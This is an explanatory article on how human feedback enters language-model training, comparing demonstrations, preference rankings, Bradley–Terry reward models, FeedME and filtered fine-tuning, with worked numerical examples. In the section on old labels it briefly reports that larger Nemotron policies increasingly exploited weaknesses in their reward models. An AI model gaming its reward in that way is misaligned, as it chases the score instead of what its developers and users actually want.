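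Training on the draft and its edited version as a preference pair uses human feedback. This is RLHF in the narrow sense if the pair trains a reward model for reinforcement learning, and in the broad sense if a method such as DPO trains on the pair directly. If training uses only the edited text, the edit is mainly a demonstration, although the annotator has also tacitly accepted the other 99 tokens. If the annotator approves the draft unchanged, SFT on it is fine-tuning on a rated output.

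It also matters which model wrote the draft that the person edited. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, asked 16 people to edit emails drafted by GPT-4 and used the finished emails as demonstrations. These people were responding to GPT-4's choices, so their edits are feedback on GPT-4 and not on any other model trained on them.

Suppose an annotator sees the model recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, throws the answer away and writes a correct one from scratch. The annotator has evaluated an output, but if only the new text goes into the SFT loss, the policy trains on an ordinary demonstration. The rejection affects training only by deciding which prompts receive new answers. That can be valuable, because it directs expensive writing to where the model is weakest, but it does not make the method RLHF in either sense. If the developer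 instead keeps the dangerous answer and trains on the pair, the rejection becomes a genuine preference label, because a person read the answer and turned it down.

### Demonstrations reused as preferences

Developers can also build such pairs without anyone reading the model's answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already been through SFT. Their method, SPIN, has the current policy $\pi_t$ answer each prompt in the SFT data. It then treats the demonstration $y$ as preferred to the model's answer $y'$, and trains the next policy to reduce:

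$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(-\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

The loss falls when the demonstration becomes more probable than it was under $\pi_t$ and when the model's own answer becomes less probable. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how far the policy moves. The new policy then answers the prompts again, and the process repeats. SPIN directly lowers the probability of the answers the model tends to give, whereas SFT lowers the probability of alternatives only as a side effect of raising the target's. Training stops changing the policy once its answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, so the goal is still imitation.

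In one example, the prompt asked how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The starting model's answer gave precise but probably made-up percentages, while the target answer included a disclaimer about having no current data. After one round, the model's answer no longer contained percentages. Over several rounds, the average score on a set of public benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. More SFT on the same data brought little or no improvement.

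Chen and colleagues correctly say that SPIN uses no additional human or AI feedback. A fixed rule labels the human-written text as the better one in every pair, and this can be wrong. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers preferred the larger supervised model's summaries to the human references 43% of the time, so the rule would have contradicted the labellers on about four in ten of that model's pairs. More careful demonstrations would lower the error rate, but only a person who reads both texts can say which pairs are wrong. Stiennon and colleagues did collect some judgements of that kind, because they included human-written references among the summaries that labellers compared. Those comparisons are real preference labels, although the pairs look just like SPIN's.

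People did not write the target answers in SPIN's experiments either. The paper describes its data as human-annotated, but the dialogues came from a collection generated with OpenAI's models. The method can use human demonstrations, but the reported gains do not depend on them.

Shaikh and colleagues use a similar method, DITTO, to fit a model to one person's style from fewer than ten demonstrations, and they do call the demonstrations feedback. They assume that the person's writing gets a reward at least as high, on average, as text from any version of the model, and they apply this assumption to individual pairs. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with the current model's text, and 20% compare one with an earlier version's text. The remaining 10% contain only model text that no person has judged. These pairs treat a later version's text as better than an earlier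 one's, on the further assumption that the model improves as it trains. In the email study, DITTO's win rate was 12 percentage points higher than SFT's, so comparisons can be useful even when no person made them.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, apply inverse reinforcement learning more directly. One of their algorithms alternates between adjusting a reward model to score demonstrations above the current policy's answers and training the policy to score well while staying close to a reference model. They explain the benefit with an example in which three possible responses start out equally likely and a person demonstrates one. SFT, carried to its limit, gives that response probability 1 and the others 0. If rewards are limited to between 0 and $R$, their method gives it $e^{R/\beta}/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL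 penalty. When $R/\beta = 2$, the demonstrated response has probability 0.79 and the other two keep about 0.11 each.

They also trained models on only the preferred responses from a set of preference pairs, then tested them on new pairs. On average, the SFT model gave higher probability to the rejected responses, while the models trained by inverse reinforcement learning gave higher probability to the preferred ones. Differences in length can affect these probabilities, but the result fits what the SFT loss leaves out. Average scores on public benchmarks rose less, from 59.47 to 61.03.

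The table applies the five questions to each of these cases.

| Case | Source | Object | Content | Route | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited draft as a target | person | the draft | training uses mainly what the edit shows | imitation of the text | supervised fine-tuning |
| Edited draft preferred to the original | person | the draft | evaluates | reward model, or directly through the loss | reinforcement learning, or a method such as DPO |
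| New answer after a failure, as a target | person | the failed answer, which training discards | shows what to do | imitation; the rejection selects the prompt | supervised fine-tuning |
| Demonstration preferred to an unread model answer | person writes the text; a rule makes the comparison | the model's own answers | shows what to do | directly through the loss | preference loss on the policy's own samples |
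| Reward model fitted to demonstrations | person writes the text; a rule makes the comparison | the model's own answers | shows what to do | reward model | reward on the policy's own samples |

Li and colleagues' reward model is the clearest example of why the test has separate questions about feedback and training. Its route and optimiser match those of narrow RLHF, since training maximises a learned reward on the policy's own samples. But no person has judged any of those samples, so the method is not RLHF in either sense. It would become RLHF, with the same training algorithm, if the rule were replaced by a labeller who reads both answers and picks the better one.

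## Rankings and preference labels: feedback that trains a reward model

In standard RLHF, people read the responses they compare, so their preference labels count as human feedback even on the strictest definition. The labels affect the policy indirectly, through a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's training in enough detail to trace how a single ranking influences the policy.

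### What the labeller did

InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. They first judged each response alone, giving it a quality score from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. They then saw all the responses together on a second screen and sorted them from best to worst. The guidance encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings, leaving out tied pairs.

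The labellers' rankings depended on their instructions as well as their tastes. When they labelled training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so a labeller who ranked a helpful answer with a small error above a cautious, correct one was following instructions. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Labellers also had to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted, since customers had written about 80% of the prompts at this stage.

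| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Written by customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | a demonstration |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of four to nine responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

### The Bradley–Terry model

A ranking gives an order, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. Most reward models get from one to the other with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a person preferring one option to another depends on the difference between their strengths. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, then:

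$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is Jeon and colleagues' formula for a person's choice, with only two options and $\beta = 1$. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss for each pair:

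$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$ and the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the predicted probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The gradient pushes the preferred response's reward up and the rejected one's down, each in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the choice the labeller didn't make, here 0.31. Once the difference reaches 3, that probability is below 0.05 and the pair has little further effect.

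Only the difference between two rewards affects the loss, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. A reward of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that a response is good. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average reward of 0.

The gap between two responses' rewards reflects the share of labellers who prefer one to the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If 69% of labellers prefer the first response, the loss is lowest when its reward is 0.8 higher. If all of them prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even if each labeller thinks the first response is only slightly better.

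### Six pairs from one ranking

Suppose a labeller ranks four answers to the serendipity prompt. A is a natural sentence, B is correct but clumsy, C misuses the word and D repeats the definition. The order A, B, C, D yields six preference labels: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Ranking $K$ responses yields $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking nine yields 36.

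If the current rewards are 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.6, the six losses run from 0.15 for A over D, where the gap is widest, to 0.55 for B over C, where it is narrowest. InstructGPT's reward model trained on their average, which is 0.35 here:

$$L_{\text{ranking}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sum covers every pair in the ranking. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

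Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in $K-1$ pairs and so could contribute to as many as eight separate updates. They then kept all the pairs from one prompt together as a single item in a training batch. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, since the reward model had to process each response only once. The pairs from one ranking also carry less information than the same number of independent choices could. Four responses give six pairs but have only 24 possible orders, so a ranking holds at most about 4.6 bits, whereas six independent choices could hold six.

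### The policy never meets a human judgement

During PPO, a reward model with 6 billion parameters scored about 256,000 responses from each policy. The researchers used this size even for the 175-billion-parameter policy because larger reward models were unstable in training. Labellers gave no feedback at this stage, as the last row of the table above shows, so their judgements influenced the policy only through the reward model's predictions.

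A method can therefore count as RLHF even if a model, rather than a person, scores the policy's outputs. InstructGPT works this way, and it is widely accepted as RLHF. A better test is whose preferences the scoring model learned to predict. InstructGPT's reward model learned from people who had read and compared responses. A reward model with the same architecture and loss could instead learn from an AI judge's choices, and its scores would then predict that judge's preferences.

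Some current systems have an even longer chain. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its open models, describes training a reward model on preference data and then using RLHF against it to produce an "alignment teacher". The final Super model first went through a round of reinforcement learning that included RLHF, then learned from the token probabilities of this teacher and several others. Each extra link can add errors, but whether the chain starts with human judgements doesn't depend on its length.

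### Pairs, ratings, strengths and comments

Labellers can express a preference in several ways, and each gives the reward model different information.

| Form of label | What it gives the reward model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | which of two responses is better | how much better, and whether either is good |
| Ranking | the order of several responses, and so many pairs | the size of the gaps, and whether any response is good |
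| Rating | a position on an absolute scale | differences between responses with the same score |
| Preference strength | which response is better, and roughly by how much | whether either is good |
| Written comment | the person's reasons | a number to train on |

These labels normally cover whole responses, though some datasets label each step of a solution.

Casper and colleagues give an example in which comparisons favour the worse option. Suppose responses of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator. Responses of type B are worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the evaluator overlooks their merits and values them at 0. B's average value is 4, so average ratings would correctly favour B, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. If nothing in the text distinguishes the two kinds of B response, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A's reward is higher than B's by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx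 0.41$, and reinforcement learning then favours A.

According to Casper and colleagues, people also apply rating scales inconsistently and give different scores depending on the order in which they see the responses.

Asking for the strength of a preference is a compromise. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested several forms of label on the same prompts and responses. Annotators working for NVIDIA rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote down why. They could reject both responses but could not call them equal. The researchers gave the three strengths a value $m$ of 1, 2 or 3 and multiplied the usual loss by it:

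$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A "much better" label then counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. In Casper and colleagues' example, suppose evaluators call A slightly better in 60% of comparisons and B much better in 40%. The total weight is 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so B gets the higher reward. However, a three-point scale cannot express a tenfold difference. If B were worth 10 in only 20% of cases, its average value of 2 would still be twice A's, but A would have the higher total weight, 0.8 to B's 0.6.

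Wang and colleagues' results suggest that ratings and preference labels complement each other, but don't show that either is better. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so comparisons picked up differences that ratings missed. But on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, a model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, while models trained on preferences scored 91.5 with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and 92.7 with the scaled version. A model trained first on ratings and then on preference strengths scored 93.7. These differences are small and come from a single base model.

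Written comments were less useful. A model trained to write the annotators' reasons before giving a verdict scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one trained to give only the verdict. A comment may contain more information than a number, but the training method has to be able to extract it.

NVIDIA has since had more success with generative reward models, which write out their own reasoning before scoring a response. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained one by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its ranking and helpfulness scores matched the labels in the data. Where people supplied those labels, the reward model still learns to predict human judgements.

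### How often labellers agree

Labellers often disagree about which response is better. Casper and colleagues cite three early studies with agreement rates of 63% to 77%, either among annotators or between annotators and researchers. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

InstructGPT's labellers, who were screened partly for agreement with the researchers' own rankings, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening does not seem to explain the first group's agreement.

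These agreement rates limit a reward model's measured accuracy. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair, 73% agreement would mean that about 84% of labellers sided with the majority, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. A reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would then match only about 84% of individual labels. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of other labellers' choices, so they predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

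Labellers sometimes disagree through carelessness and sometimes because they want different things. Casper and colleagues object that RLHF usually treats both kinds of disagreement as noise, so the majority wins. The KL-penalised objective can turn a modest majority into near-uniform behaviour. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer one of two responses and the policy initially gives both the same probability. The reward gap is 0.41, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal policy makes the majority's choice $e^{0.41/0.1} \approx 60$ times as likely as the other.

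A dataset can also show high agreement because its makers removed the disagreement. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements closest to one another, and discarded the 10% of tasks on which even those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. They also excluded pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. The procedure probably removed many careless judgements, but it would also remove those of a minority who saw something the others had missed. Agreement figures calculated after such filtering are not comparable with the 63% to 77% range, which describes labels before this kind of filtering.

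### Fresh labels and reused datasets

A reward model is most reliable on responses like the ones people compared. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons covered outputs from supervised models, with some from policies already trained with PPO. As training continues, the policy's responses become less like those outputs. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a reward model's high scores can diverge from human preferences because the initial model produced few responses that deserved high rewards.

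One remedy is to collect labels on the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, calls this iterated online RLHF. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Anthropic, and Meta with its Llama 2 models, typically ran such rounds weekly. Anthropic's final reward model scored samples from later rounds higher than those from earlier rounds. The online run used about 20% more data and better training settings than the earlier run on fixed data, so comparing the two does not isolate the benefit of fresh labels.

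Developers also have to decide how often to collect new labels. Casper and colleagues point out that relabelling too soon wastes information in the existing labels, while waiting too long lets the policy drift to where the reward model is unreliable. Fresh labels can't correct every error. If the reward model undervalues a good quality, the policy stops producing responses that have it, and labellers no longer get the chance to prefer them.

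Developers can label new responses without collecting new human judgements. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes an "online" recipe for open-source developers, most of whom can't afford to keep paying labellers. A preference model trained on existing public datasets judges each new batch of responses in place of people. The responses are on-policy, but any human judgements behind the labels are old and concern other models' outputs. Even Meta's weekly rounds mixed old and new judgements, since Llama 2's training data kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons throughout.

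NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) is a recent dataset made for reuse. It contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The annotators, who were not allowed to use language models, compared responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. The researchers trained reward models on these labels, then used the reward models to train Llama 3.3, which was not one of the 17. Training with the reward model for English-language tasks raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, an automatically judged benchmark, from 62.4 to 87.0.

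Labels on other models' outputs can therefore be very useful, although style may explain part of this gain. The same reward model preferred the better answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the worse answer was long. A reward model trained on the multilingual comparisons was much less sensitive to length, and it raised the Arena Hard score only to 69.8.

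This training is RLHF in the narrow sense, although no annotator had judged a Llama response. That may matter because, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), data from the current policy can reveal ranking errors that fixed comparisons miss.

*CroCo* (2026) tested the effect of reuse more directly, with DPO. Preference data generated by a different model improved the policy by at most 1.7 points over its baseline, and often not at all, while data generated by the policy itself improved it in most settings. This result may overstate the problem for RLHF with a reward model, because basic DPO trains on the other model's text, whereas a reward model can use what it learned from old labels to score the policy's own responses.

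NVIDIA now routinely reuses preference data. It trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and votes by users of the model-comparison site LMArena. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same dataset for a different policy, when the models that wrote the HelpSteer3 responses were at least a year and a half old. Its predecessor, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), used 82,000 preference pairs, of which about 50,000 came from the HelpSteer datasets. NVIDIA generated others by having a stronger model write a bad answer, for instance to a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, and pairing it with a weaker model's good answer. As in SPIN, a rule decided which answer counted as better, so these pairs are not human feedback, even though they trained the same reward model as the HelpSteer pairs.

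Old labels become a bigger problem as policies improve. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in their reward models, so NVIDIA trained a larger reward model on more data. NVIDIA also added newly collected preference data when training Nemotron 3.5 Super.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat teacher also went through several rounds of RLHF, but these differed from Anthropic's. After each round, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses on its own chat benchmarks and assembled data to address them. Its reward model can judge responses against written principles, so NVIDIA could change what earned a reward without retraining the reward model on new labels. The new standard would then come from the principle and the reward model's interpretation of it, and people might never have compared responses by that standard.

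## Fine-tuning on highly rated outputs: FeedME and rejection sampling

Filtered fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning on model outputs that a person or a reward model scored highly. People judge outputs, as they did for InstructGPT, but the training loss is the same one used for demonstrations. OpenAI sold access to models trained this way in 2022, and many of the people who studied them thought the models had been trained with RLHF.

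### The text-davinci-002 episode

OpenAI used the name InstructGPT both for the models in Ouyang and colleagues' paper and for models available to customers through its API, including text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. In a sidenote to its announcement, OpenAI said that the customer models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different" method, which a later publication would describe.

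"Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", an essay on the forum LessWrong, described text-davinci-002's tendency to put high probability on one specific answer where a base model would spread its probability over many. In November 2022 the writer posted a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. The writer had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned the cause. The writer removed RLHF from the essay's title and told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the essay attributed the behaviour to RLHF. The observations still stood, but as evidence about a different kind of training.

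OpenAI named the method in a model index for researchers that it published towards the end of 2022. The index is no longer on OpenAI's site, but an archived copy survives. It listed text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models under "FeedME", which it defined as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. For text-davinci-003 (released on 28 November 2022), OpenAI had used PPO with a reward model. Scale AI, which had supplied the human feedback, called text-davinci-003 "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model", unlike its predecessor, in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

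The index did not explain which models had written the samples, which matters because a model that imitates another model's text can pick up its habits. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said on Twitter that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have picked up the effects of RLHF by imitating their samples. They could equally have been models trained only on demonstrations, or earlier FeedME models. The index therefore shows how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 itself, but not how it trained the models that text-davinci-002 learned from.

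People also cited the two models in arguments about what RLHF achieves. For example, commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* compared text-davinci-002, which was tuned with supervised learning, with its successor, which was trained with RLHF. Such comparisons call for caution because, according to the index, OpenAI generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so two models could differ in their data as well as their method.

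In February 2025 the episode led to a sharper dispute on LessWrong. One participant called it a definitive case of OpenAI lying about its research. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, though a reader who was not very careful could easily confuse the two, and that individual researchers had done more than the company to clear things up. The first participant answered that practically everyone had confused the models, and challenged the second to name one person who had not before the index appeared. The first also argued that OpenAI had, at the very least, been extremely misleading for ten months of 2022.

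If the sidenote was there from the start, it is a reasonable defence against the charge of lying, because it disclosed that the method was different. It is a much weaker defence against the charge of misleading readers, because it described the difference as slight without explaining it, and the shared name made the methods easy to confuse.

Under the five questions, the rated samples in FeedME clearly count as human feedback. People rated outputs of earlier models, and those ratings determined which outputs entered the training set. The training method was supervised fine-tuning, so FeedME is RLHF in the broad sense but not the narrow one.

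### The same three responses under two methods

Suppose a policy gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and labellers rate them 7, 7 and 3. A FeedME-style filter keeps only the responses rated 7, which make up 80% of what the policy generates. The first response accounts for $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ of the training set and the second for $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. With enough samples and training, the policy ends up with probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and 0. If the developer samples and filters again, every response passes and the probabilities stay the same.

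Now suppose a reward model scores the same responses 1.0, 1.4 and 0.2, and reinforcement learning maximises the score with a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 0.1$. The ideal policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives weights of $0.5e^{10}$, $0.3e^{14}$ and $0.2e^{2}$. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give the second response a probability of about 0.970, the first 0.030, and the third about four in a million. The filter treated the first two responses as equally good and kept their original proportions, but maximising reward makes the second almost certain, even though its score is only 0.4 higher than the first's.

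The scores are the reason that reinforcement learning concentrates probability in this example and filtering does not. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the ideal policy as the starting policy updated on the evidence provided by the reward. If the reward is 1 for a response rated 7 and 0 for one rated 3, the only evidence is whether the response passed. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy under reinforcement learning then has probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and almost 0, the same as the filter's.

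*RL's Razor* (2025) generalizes this link. Filtering produces the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the current policy among all distributions that contain only accepted responses. In the example, this divergence is $\log(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$, compared with $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$ for a policy that always gives the second response. A policy gradient step then moves the policy towards the filtered distribution.

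### When the gradients match

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that expected reward rises fastest. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, estimates it from the policy's own samples. Expected reward is the sum of each response's probability times its reward, and the gradient of a probability $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so:

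$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

If $N$ fresh samples have rewards of 0 or 1, and $N_+$ of them have reward 1, the rejected samples drop out of the estimate:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;=\; \frac{N_+}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i:\,r_i=1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

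The average on the right is the direction of an SFT step on the accepted samples. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) derives this result and notes that the two steps differ only by the factor $N_+/N$, so changing the learning rate can make them equal.

This holds for the three responses if each has a single score that training raises or lowers, as each token does in the policy. The SFT step changes the scores in proportion to the target probabilities minus the current ones, which gives +0.125, +0.075 and −0.2. The policy gradient is +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. Each value is 0.8 times the SFT value, and 0.8 is the share of accepted samples.

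This equality holds only for the first step. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) explains that the first update changes the policy but not the data. Further steps on the same samples are supervised steps towards a fixed target, the successful responses of the old policy. A developer who draws new samples after every step is running REINFORCE, but one who trains to convergence on a single batch is not. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyse the range between these two cases using $S$, the number of gradient steps taken before new samples are drawn.

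The equality fails from the start if the samples come from another model. Suppose a second policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Both responses it produces earn a 7, so its expected reward cannot rise and its policy gradient is zero. SFT on the first policy's accepted samples would still move the probabilities of those two responses towards 0.625 and 0.375, although labellers rated them equally.

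The standard correction is to multiply each sample's contribution by an importance weight, which is the sample's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Here the weights are $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for the first response and $0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$ for the second. They turn the proportions 0.625 and 0.375 back into 0.8 and 0.2, which removes the pull. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) warns that such weights can become unstable when the two models differ greatly, which is why many algorithms, including PPO, limit them.

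FeedME meets neither condition. Its samples came from a mix of earlier models, and OpenAI's index describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. The derivation therefore does not show that FeedME was a form of reinforcement learning.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make a claim that also covers fixed data. They show that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse. One way to see this is to write the expected reward as an average over the model $\mu$ that supplied the data, then use the fact that $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$:

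$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[r(x,y)\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, training can change the right-hand side only through the log-probability of the accepted responses, which SFT raises. The two sides are equal when the policy matches $\mu$, and the gap between them generally grows as the policy moves away from $\mu$. In the example, policies of (0.625, 0.375, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) both have a true expected reward of 1, but the bound is about 0.98 for the first and 0.91 for the second. SFT therefore trains toward the first policy for a reason unrelated to reward.

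Qin and Springenberg use importance weights to tighten the bound, and report that this can improve on plain SFT. Their best-known result is 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points. If the weights bring SFT closer to reinforcement learning, then plain SFT is not quite equivalent to it, and "is" in the paper's title is too strong.

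Equivalence arguments can also classify too many methods as reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) rewrites SFT on a fixed demonstration as a policy gradient whose reward is 1 only when the response matches the demonstration exactly, weighted by one divided by the response's probability. A demonstration that the policy would write once in a million attempts gets a weight of a million. The algebra is correct, but SFT never samples those attempts from the policy. If being expressible as a policy gradient made a method reinforcement learning, imitating a labeller's demonstration would count too, and the term would no longer distinguish stage one of InstructGPT from stage three.

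### The argument over the name

Forum readers had already argued about whether FeedME counted as RLHF. One observed that some people used "RLHF" narrowly, for PPO against a reward model, while others used it for any reinforcement learning technique whose reward came from human reviewers, and so included FeedME. Another objected that FeedME involved no reinforcement learning on the final model. The first commenter replied that generating responses, rating them, imitating the best and repeating the process was reinforcement learning, though imitating human demonstrations was not. A third reader said this usage would be very confusing.

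The main objection concerned credit assignment, the problem of working out which of several actions earned a later reward. Suppose an agent has made three journeys: from B to a high reward, from A to a medium reward, and from A through B to a low reward. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation, can combine the first and third journeys to find the route from A through B to the high reward. Filtered fine-tuning can only imitate whole journeys the agent has made, so from A the agent will keep choosing the medium reward until it happens to try the better route.

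But REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has the same weakness. The commenter who raised the objection accepted this and rated REINFORCE as about "75% RL".

That commenter also pointed out that repeated filtering never gets beyond a typical good enough response if all such responses earn the top rating, but eventually settles on the best one if better responses are more likely to earn it. For example, suppose that the first of the three responses above gets a 7 from 60% of labellers, the second from 90%, and the third from none. After one round of filtering, the first two have probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47. After ten rounds, each with fresh samples and fresh ratings, the second response has reached 0.97. Filtering can separate these two responses, even though both can get the top rating, because labellers disagree about how often each deserves it.

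The commenter ended by proposing to drop the question of what counts as reinforcement learning and ask instead about three properties: whether the model trains on its own current samples, whether credit goes to individual steps, and whether training converges on a sharp optimum. The table shows these properties for several methods.

| Method | Samples from the current policy | Credit to individual steps | Convergence on the best response |
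|---|---|---|---|
| FeedME | no, from earlier models | no | no, it keeps a mixture of top-rated responses |
| One round of rejection sampling | only at the start | no | partly, and more so with more samples per prompt |
| Repeated rejection sampling | at the start of each round | no | yes, if the scores separate the best from the good |
| REINFORCE | at every step | no | yes, if the scores separate the best from the good |
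| PPO with a reward model | for every batch | yes, using the value function's estimates | as far as the KL penalty allows |

Describing each property separately is more informative than a yes or no, because the properties vary independently and have different effects. Training on samples from the current model exposes it to its own mistakes, and convergence on a sharp optimum affects how varied its outputs remain.

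*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of what developers call reinforcement learning is really a form of supervised fine-tuning. It focuses on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, which generates several responses to a prompt and scores each relative to the group's average. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, an action changes the agent's surroundings, and the algorithm has to trace later rewards back to earlier actions. In a language model, each token only adds to the text, the reward comes at the end, and GRPO spreads it evenly over all the tokens. The paper concludes that the model is in effect making one choice, the whole response, and that GRPO reduces to filtered fine-tuning repeated on fresh samples.

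Their version of "filtered" is unusual because it keeps incorrect responses and trains the policy away from them. The derivation also leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that the policy stays close to the one that generated the batch. They show that GRPO has no step-by-step credit assignment, which is a fair objection to the grander descriptions of it, but they do not show that it matches a method like FeedME, which discards bad responses and never refreshes its data.

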